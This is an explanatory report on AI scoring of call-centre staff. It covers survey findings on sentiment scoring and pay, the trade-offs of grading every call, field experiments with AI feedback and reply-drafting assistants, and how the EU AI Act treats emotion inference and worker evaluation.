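Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, studied call centres in the UK's telecoms and finance sectors. They surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In the survey, 81.3% of human agents in the two sectors were under constant voice recording. This recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but not always, so the share of agents whose sentiment is scored could be lower.

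Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Managers and suppliers usually said it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many union representatives doubted this, and many suspected it reacted to accents or put neurodiverse staff at a disadvantage. Workers often couldn't find out why they had lost points or how to regain them, and many managers seemed to barely understand the scoring themselves, which makes such scores of little use for coaching.

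The union representatives said in interviews that sentiment measures can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. The effect on total pay depends on how large that part is. For someone who normally earns £2,000 a month in fixed pay and £300 in variable pay, a 40% cut to the variable part would reduce total pay by £120, or about 5%. Because the 40% figure is a maximum, it doesn't show what a typical worker gains or loses.

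Workers in some of the call centres can ask a manager to review a call that the software scored badly, but in others this is difficult. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. The researchers also found that many employers consulted staff only after deciding to adopt AI, which left workers little say over its role in pay or discipline.

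This research can't establish that the right of appeal made workers less hostile to the software. Centres that offer easy appeals may also have stronger unions, more trusted managers or less pay at stake, and any of these could explain the difference. An employer could test the effect by introducing appeals at randomly chosen centres first and comparing them with the rest.

The drops in scores are also hard to interpret. The software may have made mistakes, the work may have got worse, or the software may mark more strictly than the supervisors did, which would lower a worker's score even if the calls hadn't changed. A survey of workers can't show whether customers received better service.

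### The case for scoring every call

Sampling a few calls can be unfair too. Suppose a human agent handles 90% of calls well and a reviewer grades five calls a month at random. In any month, there is an 8% chance that two or more of the five are bad, which would give a good worker a failure rate of at least 40%. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 64%. If the centre instead correctly grades all 1,000 of the agent's calls in a month, there is about a 95% chance that the share of bad ones falls between 8% and 12%.

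Full coverage also stops supervisors from choosing which calls to grade, as a quarter of the centres in COPC's survey let them do. Pannini and Benassi note that it makes recurring problems and training needs easier to spot. It may also deter cheating, since the fundraisers in the earlier call-back experiment made more suspicious pledges when they saw no checks.

Grading more calls reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't correct a consistent error, such as marking down agents with a certain accent. It also doesn't stop irrelevant details from changing an LLM judge's answers, as they did in the tests of flip rates.

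More scores also mean more mistakes to correct. If software wrongly gives 1% of calls an automatic fail, which scores zero, a worker with ten graded calls a month would receive one false zero every ten months, while a worker with 1,000 would receive ten every month. In a centre with 500 human agents, that makes 5,000 false zeros a month. At ten minutes each, checking them would take managers about 830 hours, the monthly workload of five full-time reviewers.

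A centre that promises human review has to budget for it, which reduces the saving from automation. It can limit the harm to agents by having a person listen to each call that the system fails, and by leaving pay unchanged unless that person agrees with the result. Using automated scores only for coaching would lower the stakes further, but it is worthwhile only if the feedback improves the agents' work.

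### Feedback that helped those who chose to read it

*AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a field experiment at a US software company. Abdulhalim, Kim and colleagues published the research in the *International Journal of Research in Marketing*. They built a model that predicts a customer's satisfaction rating from a call's transcript and features such as the call's length, speaking patterns and interruptions.

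One group of support staff received the company's usual coaching. Others could also open a dashboard with daily feedback from the model. Some of them saw only their own estimated performance, while others also saw their team's average.

Offering the dashboard had limited effects overall. Performance improved among staff who chose to look, but the gain was smaller when the dashboard included the comparison with colleagues. Those who looked may have been more eager to improve and might have improved even without it, so the result doesn't show that requiring everyone to read a daily score would help.

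The researchers measured performance with the model's predicted ratings rather than customers' own ratings. Someone who learned from the dashboard to interrupt less could raise the predicted rating even if customers were no happier. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company.

Even a model that predicted customer ratings perfectly would reproduce their weaknesses. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026), a summary of research on customer surveys, points out that customers can rate only what they notice right away. It raises the question of whether surveys lead staff to put visible friendliness ahead of technical quality, which is harder to judge. Daily feedback based on predicted ratings could add to any such pressure by scoring even the calls that customers never rated.

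Nordqvist gives no reason why the comparison with colleagues reduced the gain. People above the average may have relaxed, and those below it may have become discouraged. If discouragement was the cause, showing staff an AI agent's speed could do more harm, because nearly all of them would be slower. The experiment did not test a comparison with AI agents.

### When a person sends a reply that AI drafted

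Many human agents now work with software that suggests replies. Their scorecards then measure a mixture of two authors. If a person uses AI drafts in a share u of chats,

average score = (1 − u) × score on unaided chats + u × score on assisted chats

Suppose two human agents each score 70 on chats without drafts and 90 on chats with them. One uses drafts in 10% of chats and averages 72, while the other uses them in 60% and averages 82. The 10-point gap comes entirely from how often they use drafts, so it doesn't show which of them is better at the job.

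Ni and colleagues tested an AI assistant in a randomised experiment at Alibaba with 5,940 human agents, all of whom had less than a year's experience. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 of them could see AI suggestions about the customer's problem and how to solve it. They could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. The data cover about 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the trial.

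On an average day, human agents who had the assistant sent a suggestion unchanged in about 22% of their chats and edited one in about 7%. Nearly 18% of them never used it, and 6% used it in every chat. A centre that scored everyone on the same rubric would therefore compare work some agents did alone with work others did jointly with software.

The researchers also divided the human agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. The table shows how often agents used the assistant and the effect of access to it.

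| | All | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats in which they used a suggestion | 29% | 39% | 18% |
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter | 6.4% shorter | 3.9% shorter |
| Length of chat | 1.1% shorter | 5.7% shorter | No detectable change |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 0.04 higher | 0.81 higher | 0.28 lower |
| Repeat contacts within three days | No detectable change | No detectable change | 0.9 points higher |

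With the assistant, customers were slightly happier on average but came back with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant could improve how a chat went but didn't change what staff were allowed to offer. A higher customer rating on a person's record is therefore weak evidence that they solved more problems.

Before the trial, the highest-rated fifth of those who received the assistant had an average rating of 4.01, and the lowest-rated fifth 2.18. During the trial, the averages were 3.85 and 2.98, so the gap shrank by more than half in a month. Some of the weaker staff may have learned the job, but a manager couldn't tell that from the ratings alone. The experiment can't show whether they would have kept their gains without the assistant, because Alibaba gave it to everyone the day after the trial.

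Luck may explain part of the change. The researchers formed the groups from four weeks of data, with only about 33 rated chats per person, so the lowest fifth probably included people who had been unlucky and whose ratings would have risen anyway. Comparing them with similar people who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the lowest fifth (0.81) is about as large as the whole rise in their ratings (0.80), and it should be smaller if luck caused part of that rise. The true effects at both ends may be smaller than the table suggests.

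Ni and colleagues suggest that the highest-rated staff declined because the assistant disrupted the way they worked. Relying on it too much was not the cause, because they used it least. When they did use it, they spent about 27% more time away in other chats, although the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). They also took 9% longer to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. A quality manager would normally respond to a good worker's falling score by coaching the worker, but here the company's own software may have caused the fall.

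The experiment reported by Harvard shows that drafting software can also raise an agent's empathy score. With AI suggestions, human agents replied 22% faster and sent more messages. A language model rated their messages higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the largest gain in empathy. Under a rubric that scores empathy, agents would therefore get credit for sympathy the software wrote. Customers who complained repeatedly about problems such as late deliveries felt hardly any better, since better messages could not fix the deliveries.

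The same tool can make it hard to tell how experienced an agent is. Zhang and Narayandas estimated that the tool's suggestions would cut a brand-new worker's response time by about 70%, and that access to them was worth nearly five months of experience. A newcomer's fast replies may therefore reflect the tool more than the newcomer's skill.

A centre can partly separate a person's work from the AI's by recording, as Alibaba did, whether the AI drafted each message, the person edited it or the person wrote it. It can then compare people who use the assistant about equally often, or compare only their unaided chats. Comparing unaided chats works only if they are of similar difficulty, because people may save the assistant for particular kinds of problem.

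Recording who wrote each message also makes it possible to score human agents more fairly, on whether they rejected or corrected a bad draft. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated fifth of agents used the software's suggestions in 40% of chats when they and the software identified the same problem, and in 37% when they identified different ones. For the highest-rated fifth, the figures were 20% and 16%. The two groups were about equally selective, so catching bad drafts appears to be a separate skill from earning good ratings.

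That line would conflict with a response-time target, because reading a draft properly takes longer than clicking "send". It would also need to account for what the agent could have known. If a draft misstates a refund rule, the centre should count the error against the service as a whole, and against the human agent only if they had access to the correct rule and enough time to check the draft.

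### What EU law allows employers to score

The European Union's AI Act treats scoring software differently depending on whom it grades. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples from call centres. A centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger. It may use such a system to train employees, provided that the results don't reach the personnel department or affect their assessment or promotion. It may also track customers' anger, for example to help staff cope with it. The guidelines are non-binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case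 needs its own assessment.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, a facial expression or a way of typing. Software may detect that someone raised their voice, but it may not infer from this that an employee is angry, and calling the result an "attitude" doesn't avoid the ban. The ban doesn't cover judging tone from written text, so human agents on the phone have a protection from sentiment scoring that agents on chat lack. It probably doesn't cover software that analyses only the words in a call transcript either, although the guidelines' example is a written article rather than a transcript.

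A second set of rules covers scoring in general. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software intended to monitor or evaluate workers as high-risk, whether or not the results affect their pay. This includes software that judges the quality of their work, so an LLM judge that grades human agents for their managers would normally be high-risk. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements that include human oversight, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change their classification.

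The Act exempts some lower-risk systems, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their work performance. Under the draft guidelines, software that supports workers without pressing them to produce more is not high-risk if it reports only to them, even when it compares their results with a company average. A dashboard like the one in the feedback experiment could meet these conditions if managers had no access to it.

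| What the software does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers a human agent's anger from their voice, for a performance review | Banned |
| Infers a customer's anger from their voice | Allowed, but high-risk |
| Grades a human agent's chats for a manager | Allowed, but high-risk |
| Points out possible mistakes to the human agent alone | Not high-risk |
| Grades an AI agent's tone or accuracy | Outside both sets of rules on workers |

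The rules on emotion inference and human oversight protect people, so a centre can let software score an AI agent's tone of voice on every call and adjust the agent's settings without asking anyone. Using the same scorecard on staff could break the ban on inferring emotions, and the centre would have to provide human oversight of scoring on the other items.

Under the 2026 regulation, those duties don't apply to systems that evaluate workers until 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private centre could install scoring software before December 2027 and avoid the new duties until it made a significant design change. An LLM judge may not stay exempt for long because suppliers often replace the underlying model, but it is unclear whether that would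 count as a significant design change. The ban on inferring emotions applies to both old and new systems.

The UK, where Pannini and Benassi did their research, has no AI-specific legislation. They call for a legal requirement of meaningful human oversight there.
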